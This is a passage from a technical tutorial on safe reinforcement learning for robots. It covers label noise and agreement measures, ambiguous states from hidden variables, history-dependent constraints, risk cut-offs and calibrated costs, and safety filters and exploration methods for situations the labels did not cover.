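In robotics, *EmbodiSafety* (2026) reports 99% agreement between people who judged responses to household and workplace hazards. Experts had already rechecked 9% of the original annotations, and some of the cases had been removed, which probably made the rest easier to agree on. *SafeStage* (2026) warns that people who label videos of robot arms can overlook brief contacts and small violations of a required clearance. Agreement rates don't reveal these errors when two people overlook the same contact.

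For AI systems that answer questions, the figures depend heavily on what people have to decide:

- In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels.
- In *BabelSafe* (2026), people matched the dataset's own labels 88.1% of the time on ordinary queries, but only 72.6% of the time on responses written to lie close to the limit of a safety rule.
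- In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), two radiologists agreed on 79.4% of the labels for "unsafe" and 59.8% of those for "high-risk".

Some of this disagreement comes from labellers applying different standards rather than making mistakes. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people each reviewed the same 76 responses that an automated judge had labelled unsafe. One relabelled 5 of them as safe, another 7 and the third 15.

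High agreement can also be misleading when danger is rare. Two people who each flip 5% of labels independently agree on 90.5% of states, whether danger is common or rare. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

> κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two labellers, κ is 0.81 if half the states are dangerous but only 0.14 if 1% are, because both then call nearly every state safe and would agree 88.9% of the time by chance. *SameFact* (2026) encountered this problem and calls κ unstable when one label dominates. For a safety dataset, the share of one labeller's unsafe labels that the other repeats is more informative.

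### Asking several people

If three labellers each make mistakes on 10% of states, independently of one another, their majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Tripling the labelling work cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. In the rare-danger example, where the error rate was 5%, it would reduce false alarms from 495 to about 72 and missed dangers from 5 to fewer than one on average.

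Majority voting helps much less near the boundary. If each labeller is wrong 45% of the time there, it takes about 360 labellers to bring the majority's error rate down to 2.8%.

Three answers can also be combined in ways other than a majority vote. The table gives the error rates when raters make independent mistakes 10% of the time, next to the results for the 120 dashcam accident clips that Vasileva's raters judged.

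| Call it unsafe if | Missed dangers (calculated) | False alarms (calculated) | Clips with a warning before the marked start of the hazard | Clips with no warning before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three says so | 0.1% | 27.1% | 52% | 3% |
| At least two say so | 2.8% | 2.8% | 29% | 9% |
| All three say so | 27.1% | 0.1% | 14% | 29% |

The choice of rule moves the boundary, so it is a safety decision. Once a policy starts exploiting missed dangers, they do more harm than false alarms, so a designer may prefer the first rule and accept a slower robot.

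All these calculations assume independent mistakes. Suppose that half of each labeller's 10% error rate comes from states that all three misjudge, perhaps because the camera angle makes gaps look larger. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of states, and adding labellers cannot bring this below 5%. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations in which the majority human label for the user's intent differed from the majority label of three language models, and found two systematic kinds of human error. The models, all given the same detailed definitions, were also unanimous more often than the people, but three models can misapply a definition in the same way.

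### Finding wrong labels during training

Another approach is to let a classifier look for the mistakes. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, tried this with an agent that has no reward function and learns only from a teacher who calls its actions good or bad. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on a few dozen correct labels to predict the teacher's answer for a state and action.
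2. For each new batch of feedback, calculate how strongly each label contradicts the classifier.
3. If a share p of all labels is wrong, keep the share 1 − p that contradicts it least.
4. Flip some of the labels that contradict it most.
5. Train both the agent and the classifier on the kept and flipped labels.

The idea relies on neural networks learning consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions. In the pole-balancing task, with 30% of labels wrong, starting with 25 correct labels was enough, and the share of correct labels after filtering eventually reached about 95%. At the same error rate, the agent also beat the standard method in a lunar-landing task and a task with a locked door. With 40% wrong, it still did best, but its balancing became unstable and it no longer landed reliably. When the starting labels also contained mistakes, the method still worked at error rates of 10%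 and 20% but did worse at 30%. Given unlimited feedback, even the standard method eventually learned to balance the pole with 40% of labels wrong, as the flip-rate formula predicts for equal rates.

The method relies on demanding assumptions. It needs to know p, both kinds of mistake have to be equally likely, and a script supplied the feedback. The teacher also judged whether each action was the best one, so bad examples were plentiful. In the rare-danger example, the filter could remove most of the correct warnings. If the classifier starts out calling everything safe, all 590 unsafe labels contradict it. Dropping the 500 most suspicious labels would then remove about 80 of the 95 correct warnings, and step 4 would change some of them to safe labels.

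Later methods for learning costs have no such filter and rely on the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Low, Gong and Kumar tested TraCeS with up to 20% of its labels flipped, using 1,000 labelled trajectories and a true budget of 25. On three of four tasks, the average cost stayed within the budget with 10% of labels wrong and exceeded it slightly, if at all, with 20%. On the fourth, which used a hopping robot, the cost rose from 18 to 34 with 5% wrong and to 49 with 20%. Results varied widely between runs, but they don't support relying on a learned budget when labels are doubtful. PbCRL, the comparison-based method of Li and colleagues, was also sensitive to wrong labels. Flipping 5% of comparisons on the Goal task increased the gap between its learned costs and the true ones by almost half, though the gap was still much smaller than the standard model's with perfect labels.

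A better training algorithm may not help either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved algorithms for training language models on problems with checkable answers. When many of the reference answers were wrong, none did noticeably better than the basic algorithm.

### The same mistake in a written cost

A formula makes no random errors. At 2 m/s, with the dry-floor friction of 0.6, it always puts the boundary at 0.34 m, and applying it to more states only repeats the error. Random labelling errors, however, lose influence as labels accumulate.

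A hand-written cost formula can also have the wrong structure. Low and colleagues give the example of a fixed cost for each second that a car spends outside its lane. Leaving the lane slowly to avoid an animal may be the safest choice, while leaving it at high speed on a clear road is dangerous. No single constant is right for both cases, so the designer has to add speed and obstacles to the formula.

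A wrong friction value in the formula is easier to repair than wrong labels. A few braking tests from 2 m/s would expose it, and the designer would only have to change one number. If labellers had made the same mistake about the floor, their labels would also be systematically wrong, and someone would have to watch the recordings again to correct them. Comparing the labels with the formula wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both would put the boundary at 0.34 m.

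## When the same state is sometimes safe and sometimes dangerous

Labels can conflict even when all of them are correct. At 2 m/s and 0.7 m from a person, the corridor robot can stop in time on a dry floor but not on a wet one. Suppose from now on that the floor is wet 20% of the time. A labeller who can see the floor in the recordings will call this state unsafe in 20% of them and safe in the rest, although the robot measures the same speed and distance every time. The state is *ambiguous* because its description covers both safe and dangerous situations.

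Unlike labeller mistakes, these conflicts remain however often people recheck the recordings. They have four possible causes.

| Cause | Example | Information that would settle the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | The floor may be wet or dry | A moisture reading |
| History | The robot also carries parts from an oven, and a third hot part in a row overheats its battery | The previous two loads |
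| Action | At 2 m/s and 1.1 m on a wet floor, the robot avoids a collision only if it brakes now | The command it is about to carry out |
| Chance | Someone may step out of a doorway | None that exists beforehand |

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction among unintended side effects. Some occur only sometimes under the same conditions, while others have triggers the agent cannot observe.

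### Finding the cause

To find the cause, the designer collects examples that have the same state but different labels, adds one piece of information, and asks the labeller to judge them again. If all the examples with the same added information now get the same label, the state was missing that information. For example, if a wet floor is the cause, then of 100 recordings at 2 m/s and 0.7 m, the 20 unsafe ones would all show a wet floor and the 80 safe ones a dry floor. Grouping the same recordings by the previous two loads would leave about 20% unsafe in every group, so history isn't the cause here. Causes can combine, so the designer should also try adding two pieces of information together when neither works alone. If some labels still conflict, the designer can treat the conflict as chance, although it may come from a variable that nobody thought of.

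Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measure how much of the uncertainty about the label a sensor removes:

> score = (H(label) − H(label | sensor)) / H(label)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the label is certain. A score of 1 means the sensor determines every label, and 0 means it gives no information about them. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. A colour camera scored 0.22 and an infrared camera 0.80. Their accuracies were closer, at 87% and 97%, probably because most examples were safe and a classifier that always predicted "safe" would have done well. The method estimates a lower bound, so a low score can also mean that the classifier was too weak to use the sensor's information.

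### Why more labels and better formulas don't help

More labels of the same kind only make the 20% estimate more precise. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator with no ambulances. On a real road, the agent confidently keeps driving when it should pull over for an ambulance, because it can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without.

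A single "unsafe" label proves that a state can be dangerous, but no number of "safe" labels proves that it is always safe. If floors were wet only 1% of the time, it would take about 300 recordings of the 0.7 m state for a 95% chance of including at least one wet floor. Majority voting makes this worse. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried it on conflicting labels, it mostly predicted "safe", because safe labels were much more common.

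A hand-written cost that uses only speed and gap has the same problem, since any single friction value is wrong on some floors. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove more generally that a rule that receives the same inputs in a safe and a dangerous situation gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

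They also measure how cautious this forces the designer to be. They group similar states and actions and call the share of safe examples that fall in a group with at least one dangerous example the *overlap*. A rule that gives one answer per group must forbid at least this share of the safe examples to permit none of the dangerous ones. Suppose the corridor robot's recordings at 2 m/s are spread evenly over gaps from 0 to 2 m. All the dry-floor examples between 0.34 and 1.02 m then share a speed and gap with dangerous wet-floor ones. These make up 36% of the safe examples, so any rule based only on speed and gap must forbid at least that share to permit no dangerous state.

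The hand-written cost has one advantage in a simulator, where it can use the true friction. The policy then incurs an average cost of 0.2 over many visits to the 0.7 m state, which equals its actual risk if the simulated floors are wet as often as the real ones. A real robot without a friction sensor loses this advantage.

### Adding a sensor or a feature

The most direct remedy for a hidden variable is to measure it. In the wax experiment, a safety system with both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials.

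A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows that a missing variable can badly mislead training. A vehicle had to leave a hot plate before it overheated, but the colour images showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. The safety system trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where the damage never became visible.

A sensor can help even if the robot carries it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third version of the wax system that received colour images and had to predict the infrared ones. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the system with both cameras. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

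New sensors can also miss things. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a thermal camera let a robot tell hot bottles from cold ones, but the cold bottle was harder to locate in the dark because it could be close to the background temperature.

Before buying a sensor, a designer should check whether the existing data already contain the missing information. Many robots compress camera images into a short list of numbers, which can discard information that matters for safety. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a ball in a simulated maze that also contained a block. The block was visible in the camera images but could not be inferred from the ball's position and speed. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A classifier then judged whether each push was safe, using one of three kinds of compressed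 observation.

| How the compression learned what to keep | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| By predicting what happens next | 0% | 30% |
| By predicting what happens next and the safety labels | 10% | 32% |
| From the safety labels alone | 86% | 16% |

The cut-offs were set so that all three classifiers accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall. But the classifier in the top row accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, while the one in the bottom row accepted 3%. A planner steering the ball reached 39% of its goals when the top-row classifier checked its actions and 72% when the bottom-row classifier did. The result comes from a single simulated maze, but it suggests a simple test, which is to change only the hidden variable and see whether the classifier's output changes.

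### Adding memory

When the label depends on history, the designer can add the relevant history to the state. For the corridor robot, a counter of consecutive hot parts is enough. The cost is 1 if the counter is at 2 and the robot picks up another hot part, and 0 otherwise. Without the counter, any rule has to either forbid every hot part or permit them all.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, build such counters automatically from rules that someone has written as temporal logic formulas. In one task in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), an agent may travel between two corners of a square only if it visits a third corner on the way. This task needs a counter because no reward or penalty computed one step at a time can express the rule.

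Often, though, nobody knows in advance which part of the history matters. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) add that enlarging the state by hand can make the agent's main task much harder to compute and may require a lot of new data. They instead trained a network to classify whole episodes. But training the agent directly on one score per episode can discourage every action in that episode.

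Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, split the score into steps, as they later did in TraCeS. "Non-Markovian" means that safety depends on more than the present state and action. Their method learns its own summary of the past, a list of numbers h, as follows:

1. Set h to zeros at the start of an episode.
2. At each step, feed the state, the action and h into a recurrent neural network, a type of network that carries information forward in time. It outputs the probability that the step is safe and an updated h.
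3. Multiply the probabilities of all the steps to get the probability that the episode is safe.
4. Train the network with cross-entropy loss on safe and unsafe labels for whole episodes and for stretches of them.
5. Train the policy with h as an extra input, so that it can also take the past into account.

If labellers marked deliveries with three hot parts in a row as unsafe, h could learn to encode something like the counter, even though nobody programmed the network to count.

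Taking logarithms turns the product in step 3 into a sum with one score per step, which suits ordinary training algorithms. The goal is for at least 90% of episodes to be safe, but training uses a stricter condition, that the average of log P(episode safe) is at least log 0.9. Suppose nine episodes are certain to be safe and a tenth episode has a 1% chance of being safe. The average probability is 0.901, which just meets the goal, but the average logarithm is −0.46, well below the required −0.105.

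Low and Kumar tested the method on nine simulated tasks.

| Tasks | Rule that the agent had to follow |
|---|---|
| Walker2D, Hopper, HalfCheetah | Keep a moving average of speed below a limit (for Walker2D, over the last 50 steps) |
| Ball Circle, Car Circle | Spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a permitted zone |
| Ball Run, Car Run | The same, and stay below a speed limit |
| Navigation | Spend no more than one step of the whole episode in a dangerous zone |
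| Air conditioning | Never let the server room get too hot for two steps in a row |

The training data for each task came from about 400,000 episodes of an agent learning without constraints. A script with access to the rule labelled the episodes, and the network classified 97–99% of them correctly. On the seven robot tasks, the resulting agents learned to follow the hidden rules while still doing the tasks well, although an unconstrained agent earned more reward. A version trained on the original 90% condition instead of the stricter one missed the target on all seven tasks.

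To find out what memory adds, the researchers also trained an agent whose policy and cost predictions did not use h. It learned from the same step scores, but its predicted cost for a given state and action was an average over all the histories that can lead to them. The agent with memory did better on Walker2D, Hopper and Car Circle. On most of the other tasks, the agent without memory did reasonably well.

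Low and Kumar attribute this to the link between present and past states, since an agent that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while. A memoryless agent can also be safe in these tasks by following a simpler, stricter rule. An agent that never exceeds the speed limit keeps its average speed within the limit, and one that never leaves the zone cannot spend too long outside it. This works less well for the hot-part rule, because its simplest strict version forbids all hot parts.

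The labels would also be hard to get from people. A person can easily notice a third hot part, but few could judge by eye whether a robot spent more than three of the last 20 steps outside a zone.

### Labelling the action

If the labels for a state stop conflicting once the labeller sees the next command, the cost should depend on both state and action. The label also has to specify what happens after the action. Mootz and colleagues call an action dangerous if it makes the ball collide during the action or the braking that follows.

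The labeller should judge the action that the agent would take. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared two ways of collecting such judgements in a game where an agent had to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit, but couldn't tell them apart. In one, a simulated supervisor corrected the agent's mistakes. In the other, the supervisor played, and every difference from what the agent would have done was recorded as a mistake by the agent. Such a difference may be harmless, since a state can have several acceptable actions. A good player also rarely gets into the situations where the agent goes wrong, so few of them are labelled. When the supervisor objected only to serious mistakes, classifiers that learned from corrections scored 0.64 out of 1 at finding the agent's blind spots in states they had seen, while those that learned from the supervisor's play scored 0.21.

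### Choosing a cut-off

When the missing information is unavailable or the cause is chance, the best a classifier can do is give the correct probability. For the corridor robot at 2 m/s and 0.7 m, this is 20%. The usual cut-off of one half turns it into "safe", and the robot may enter the state as often as it likes. Over ten independent encounters, the probability of at least one on a wet floor is

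> 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A better cut-off takes into account how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability of danger, and measure harm in detours, so that one collision is as bad as H detours. Entering the state has an expected harm of p × H, while avoiding it costs one detour. The robot should therefore avoid the state when

> p > 1/H

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a detour, the cut-off is a 2% probability of collision, and the probability in the 0.7 m state is far above that. A cut-off of 50% would be right only if a collision were twice as bad as a detour. Nobody can state the ratio exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. At a collision probability of 20%, for example, avoiding the state is better for any ratio above 5.

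A low cut-off needs accurate probabilities, which require many labels. If the true risk is 3%, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 recordings of the state contain no danger. The way people train classifiers on rare dangers can also distort the probabilities. Ramakrishnan and colleagues repeat the unsafe examples until they are as common as the safe ones, because otherwise the classifier might learn to label everything safe. If each unsafe example appears 49 times, a true risk of 2% comes out as 50%. They therefore set aside 30% of the original data to correct the cut-off afterwards.

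The agent used a classifier trained on corrections to decide when to ask for help. In a flying game with hidden hazards, it scored −316 on average if it never asked and 13 if it always did. With the classifier, it asked 14% of the time and scored −125, which is much better than never asking, but it still made many errors.

A cautious cut-off can make up for a missing sensor, but it also blocks more harmless actions. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera could show a spill once it had started, but not whether the bottle was full. A touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication of that. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set each system's cut-off so that it would permit about 12% of spills. The camera-only system had to intervene whenever the predicted risk reached 2%, compared with 24%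 for the system that also had touch. Both then allowed 14% of full bottles to spill, but the camera-only system permitted 18% of the harmless tilts of empty bottles, while the system with touch permitted 60%.

### Using the probability as the cost

The designer can also skip the cut-off and use the probability itself as the cost. If the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 20% of the states with a score of 0.2 really are dangerous, and likewise for every other score, then

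> E(p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T) = expected number of dangerous states visited

where p₀ to p_T are the scores of the states in an episode. The budget then has a plain meaning: a budget of 0.05 allows one dangerous state in every 20 deliveries, on average.

If a cut-off turns each state's risk into a cost of 0 or 1, the total cost no longer measures the risk of a delivery. Suppose that on each delivery the robot passes through one state with a 20% risk of being dangerous and ten with a 1% risk. The expected number of dangerous states is 0.3, but the measured cost is 0 with a cut-off of 50% and 1 with a cut-off of 2%. The 2% cut-off is still a sensible rule for single decisions.

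Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a useful inequality:

> P(at least one unsafe visit) ≤ expected number of unsafe visits

A budget of 0.05 therefore also ensures that at most 5% of deliveries include a dangerous state. The expected number of dangerous states and the probability of at least one can be far apart, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that limiting one is not equivalent to limiting the other. For example, the expected number of the ten encounters at 0.7 m that happen on a wet floor is 2, whether or not the floor changes between encounters. If the floor changes independently each time, the probability of at least one dangerous encounter is 89%. If all ten take place on the same day, with the floor either wet or dry throughout, the probability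 is only 20%, but on a wet day all ten are dangerous.

Training with a Lagrange multiplier λ converts the budget back into a harm ratio. If a detour loses 1 unit of reward, the robot gains by entering a state only when λp is below 1, where p is the probability that the state is dangerous. A final λ of 50 therefore corresponds to a cut-off of 2%. If λ settles at 3, the budget treats a dangerous visit as only three times as bad as a detour, and the designer may want to tighten it.

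The calibration has to hold for the states the trained policy visits, which can differ from those in the recordings. For example, a robot that learns a route past the washrooms may meet wet floors more than 20% of the time at the same speed and gap.

### Rare disasters and many small risks

Adding up collision probabilities treats one visit with a 20% risk as equal to twenty visits with a 1% risk each. If collisions are equally severe, both cause the same harm on average. But the sum treats a light bump as equal to a serious injury, and it allows the agent to concentrate its risk in a few very dangerous episodes.

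*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example of such concentration. An agent can repeat an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or it can stop. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy does exactly 5 in every episode. If damage only has to average 5, another policy earns the same average reward by continuing with probability 5/6 at each step. It does no damage in 17% of episodes and at least 10 units in 16%.

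The usual solution is to add a separate hard limit. Wachi and colleagues describe constraints that must hold at every step with probability 1. For the corridor robot, such a constraint could forbid every state with a risk above 2%, whatever the reward, while a budget of 0.05 limits the sum of the smaller risks. Without the hard limit, the robot could still drive through the 0.7 m state at 2 m/s on every fourth delivery, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The budget is also necessary, because the hard limit alone would let the robot stay at a risk of 1.9% for all 500 steps of a delivery, for an expected 9.5 dangerous states.

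Manganaris and colleagues enforce a limit of this kind by training a network to predict the worst future moment after each action, instead of the total future cost. The agent then chooses the most rewarding action among those whose worst moment is still safe. They argue that this is easier to learn, because the network only has to predict whether a violation will occur, and that it leaves no budget to tune. But the agent can still violate the limit if the network's predictions are wrong.

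More severe harms need stricter limits, which are harder to base on labels. If a collision above 1 m/s is as bad as 500 detours, its cut-off is 0.2%. To be 95% confident that a state's risk is below 0.2%, the designer would need about 1,500 independent recordings of the state with no dangerous cases. For such harms, it is usually more practical to assume that the floor is always wet and require the full 1.02 m at 2 m/s.

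## States, tasks and robots the labels did not cover

People can label only a small part of what a robot will meet. After training, it may drive faster than in any recording or take a new route, and its owner may copy its cost function to a machine with different brakes. A learned cost function still returns a number in these cases, even where no label supports it. To separate this problem from the hidden water of the previous section, every floor in the examples from now on is wet, so the corridor robot needs 1.02 m to stop from 2 m/s.

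### How far a label reaches

Suppose the designer knows that stopping distance grows with the square of the speed v, but doesn't know the constant k in the rule

> unsafe if k·v² > gap

The correct value of k is about 0.255. At 1 m/s, a labeller called a gap of 0.4 m safe and a gap of 0.15 m unsafe, so k must lie between 0.15 and 0.4. The table shows what this range determines at other speeds.

| Speed | Unsafe for every k that fits | Depends on k | Safe for every k that fits |
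|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Below 0.15 m | 0.15–0.40 m | Above 0.40 m |
| 2 m/s | Below 0.60 m | 0.60–1.60 m | Above 1.60 m |
| 3 m/s | Below 1.35 m | 1.35–3.60 m | Above 3.60 m |

The values of k that fit the labels form what Bennett and colleagues call the *version space*. The states in the third column are the *region of disagreement*. In general, if F is the class of safety functions that the designer considers possible and D is the set of labels, then

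> version space = { f in F : f agrees with every label in D }
>
> region of disagreement for action a = { s : two functions in the version space disagree on whether a is safe in s }

A measurement narrows predictions about unlabelled states more than a label does. For example, measuring a single stop from 1 m/s at between 0.23 and 0.27 m shrinks the uncertain range at 2 m/s from a metre to 16 cm. Bennett and colleagues illustrate that measurements keep this advantage even when they are noisy and the labels are not.

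In this example, three more labels, each in the middle of the remaining range, would narrow k to a range of about 0.03. This works because k is the only unknown number. If F contained every possible function, the region of disagreement would include every unlabelled state, however many labels there were.

A class that is too narrow is more dangerous. Suppose the designer wrongly assumed that stopping distance grows in proportion to speed. Many labels at 1 m/s would put the boundary at 0.255 m for that speed, and so at 0.51 m for 2 m/s. All the remaining candidates would give the same boundary, so nothing would prompt anyone to ask for a label at 2 m/s. A robot travelling at 2 m/s, 0.6 m from a person, would be in a permitted state but would hit the person at about 1.3 m/s.

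### Exploring only where every candidate agrees

Bennett and colleagues use the region of disagreement in an algorithm called SABRE, which lets an agent explore without taking an unsafe action. It works as follows:

1. Start with a fallback policy that is known to be safe, such as staying parked, and with any labels that already exist.
2. Find the policies that are safe according to every function in the version space.
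3. Among these, train a policy whose only reward is for reaching the region of disagreement.
4. Run it for a batch of episodes. Afterwards, ask the labeller about each visited state and each action on which the candidates disagree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then return to step 2, because the new labels have made more policies certainly safe.
6. When the rounds are over, train on the real reward, using only policies that are certainly safe.

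The labeller therefore judges actions that the agent hasn't taken. In the corridor, the robot could drive at 2 m/s to a gap of 1.7 m, which is safe for every k that fits the labels. The labeller would then say whether driving on for one more decision, to 1.5 m, would be safe. A "yes" lowers the upper limit on k from 0.4 to 0.375, so the robot may go to 1.5 m next time. The robot can approach the true boundary from the safe side this way.

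A simpler method would pursue the real reward from the start and switch to the fallback whenever the agent is unsure. Bennett and colleagues point out that nothing would then make the agent resolve its uncertainty, so nobody can say how quickly the region of disagreement will shrink. They designed their test around this problem, with a low-reward path where the agent quickly learned which actions were safe and a high-reward path where it learned this slowly. Over 7,000 short episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the states and actions it met. It eventually performed about as well as PPO, which took many unsafe actions during training.

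The method is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action, and its final policy is close to the best safe one with high probability. If ε is the shortfall in reward that the designer will accept, the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). Halving ε therefore at least doubles the number of episodes but adds only a fixed number of labels.

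All of this rests on strong assumptions. Every label has to be correct, and the true boundary has to be in F. Assuming proportional stopping distances violates the second requirement. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. The fallback also has to be safe wherever the agent might need it, and braking a moving robot is safe only while there is still room to stop.

### Training moves the policy off the labels

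Most learned cost functions use a single neural network, which outputs one cost per state without indicating what other costs would also fit the labels. When training moves the policy into unlabelled states, the network's outputs there can't be told apart from costs that the labels support.

Even rare errors in such states can cause harm. Suppose the corridor robot could take any of 20 dangerous, unlabelled shortcuts, and the network has an independent 5% chance of wrongly permitting each one. The chance that it permits at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a permitted shortcut saves time, training steers the robot towards it.

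Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe this problem in methods that learn from recordings of safe behaviour. Such methods train a network to estimate the probability φ that each step resembles the recordings, and favour episodes according to

> e^reward × φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ_T

Suppose two deliveries are identical except that one passes through a state with φ = 0.5 and earns 1 more unit of reward. That delivery's score is e × 0.5 ≈ 1.36 times the other's, so training pushes the agent towards it. Any extra reward above log 2, or about 0.69, has the same effect. The same formula can make an agent too cautious, because one step with φ near zero brings the score of a whole episode close to zero, even if the agent returns to safety immediately.

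The SafeQIL algorithm evaluates single steps. In a state unlike the recorded ones, the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. If the predicted value of an action there exceeds the value of the most similar recorded state, training also lowers that prediction. A shortcut through unfamiliar states therefore no longer looks better than the known route, but the agent can still gain by returning to familiar states.

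Other remedies also treat the area around known hazards as dangerous. The method of Gao and colleagues relies on unsafe states the agent has already visited, so it offers no protection against a new kind of hazard. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives a language model a description of the task and the constraint, and instructs it to write a stricter cost function that also marks states near the unsafe ones. According to the paper, the language model's output may not be reliable by itself.

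### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

Some robots have a *safety filter*, which checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it would lead to danger. Recent filters for robots with cameras rely on a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. People or programs label only visible failures, such as a collision. A classifier turns these labels into a margin ℓ, which is negative for a failure, and reinforcement learning inside the world model then finds a safety value V that satisfies

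> V(s) = min( ℓ(s), largest V(next state) over all actions )

V is the margin at the worst future moment if the robot does everything it can to stay safe. When V is negative, the state belongs to the inevitable-failure set. The robot learns what a collision looks like from the labels, but how early it has to act depends on the world model. Errors in that model can therefore shift the boundary of the set, as they could in ReQueST.

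*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, but whose training recordings never showed it entering one of them. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that area, it generated images of the car jumping to a safe place. The predictions therefore gave the filter no basis for blocking the route.

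Their remedy, UNISafe, works as follows:

1. Train several extra networks on the same recordings, from different random starting points, to predict the next latent state.
2. For each state and action, measure how much the networks disagree.
3. Treat a disagreement above a threshold ε as a failure, like a collision. Conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method, sets the threshold from recordings kept out of training.
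4. Compute V so that the robot avoids both collisions and these unfamiliar situations.

With u for the disagreement and κ for a positive scaling factor, the new margin is

> min( ℓ, κ(ε − u) )

The measure of disagreement, u, leaves out ordinary randomness. If people step out of a doorway unpredictably, all the networks can learn the same spread of outcomes, and u stays low. It is high only where the recordings contained too little data for the networks' predictions to match. It has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state, because the predicted state can look normal, as it did when the car jumped. Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three tasks with cameras, including a game of Jenga in which a person steered a robot arm, and it kept the robots away from both familiar and unfamiliar failures.

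Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, so their disagreement doesn't always reveal an error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low even inside the zone. The earlier filters, including UNISafe, reacted too little, and the car hit an obstacle.

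Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. Their filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted state and bases its decision on the lowest V within that radius. Good predictions keep the radius small, so the filter rarely interferes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. At the start of a run, when there are few observations, the filter uses its maximum radius.

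This remedy works only if the error shows up while there is still time to act. Suppose the corridor robot's world model came from dry floors. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 2 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 1.41 m/s, but on a wet floor the robot is still moving at 1.80 m/s. The error is obvious, but if the robot starts braking only 0.4 m from the person, as a dry-floor model would allow, it detects the error too late. Gentle braking earlier in the corridor wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the robot slows equally well on wet and dry floors until it brakes harder than about 2 m/s². To detect the error in time, it would have to test its brakes hard, well away from people.

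Neither disagreement nor prediction error is sure to help if the compressed images leave out the hazard, as they left out the block in the maze that Mootz and colleagues studied.

### What safe demonstrations reveal

When the robot changes, it matters which set of states the constraint describes. This is easiest to see in *inverse constraint learning*, which infers a constraint from recordings of people or programs doing a task safely. Because these recordings amount to many "safe" labels and no "unsafe" ones, the method assumes that the demonstrator wanted a known reward and looks for high-reward behaviour that the demonstrator avoided.

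It might seem that this would reveal where the obstacles are. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the method recovers the inevitable-failure set instead. The argument has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the reward, without a constraint but with a bonus for varied behaviour. Because of the bonus, it visits every state at least occasionally.
2. Assume the demonstrator has the same bonus but never fails. The demonstrator then visits every state except those in the inevitable-failure set, since entering one of them would lead to failure later.
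3. Train a classifier to tell the agent's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score log(agent's visit rate / demonstrator's visit rate).
4. This score is infinite where the demonstrator's visit rate is zero and finite everywhere else. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly the inevitable-failure set.

In the corridor, a skilled operator driving the robot at 2 m/s never comes closer than 1.02 m to a person. The method would put the boundary at that distance without being given any information about stopping distances.

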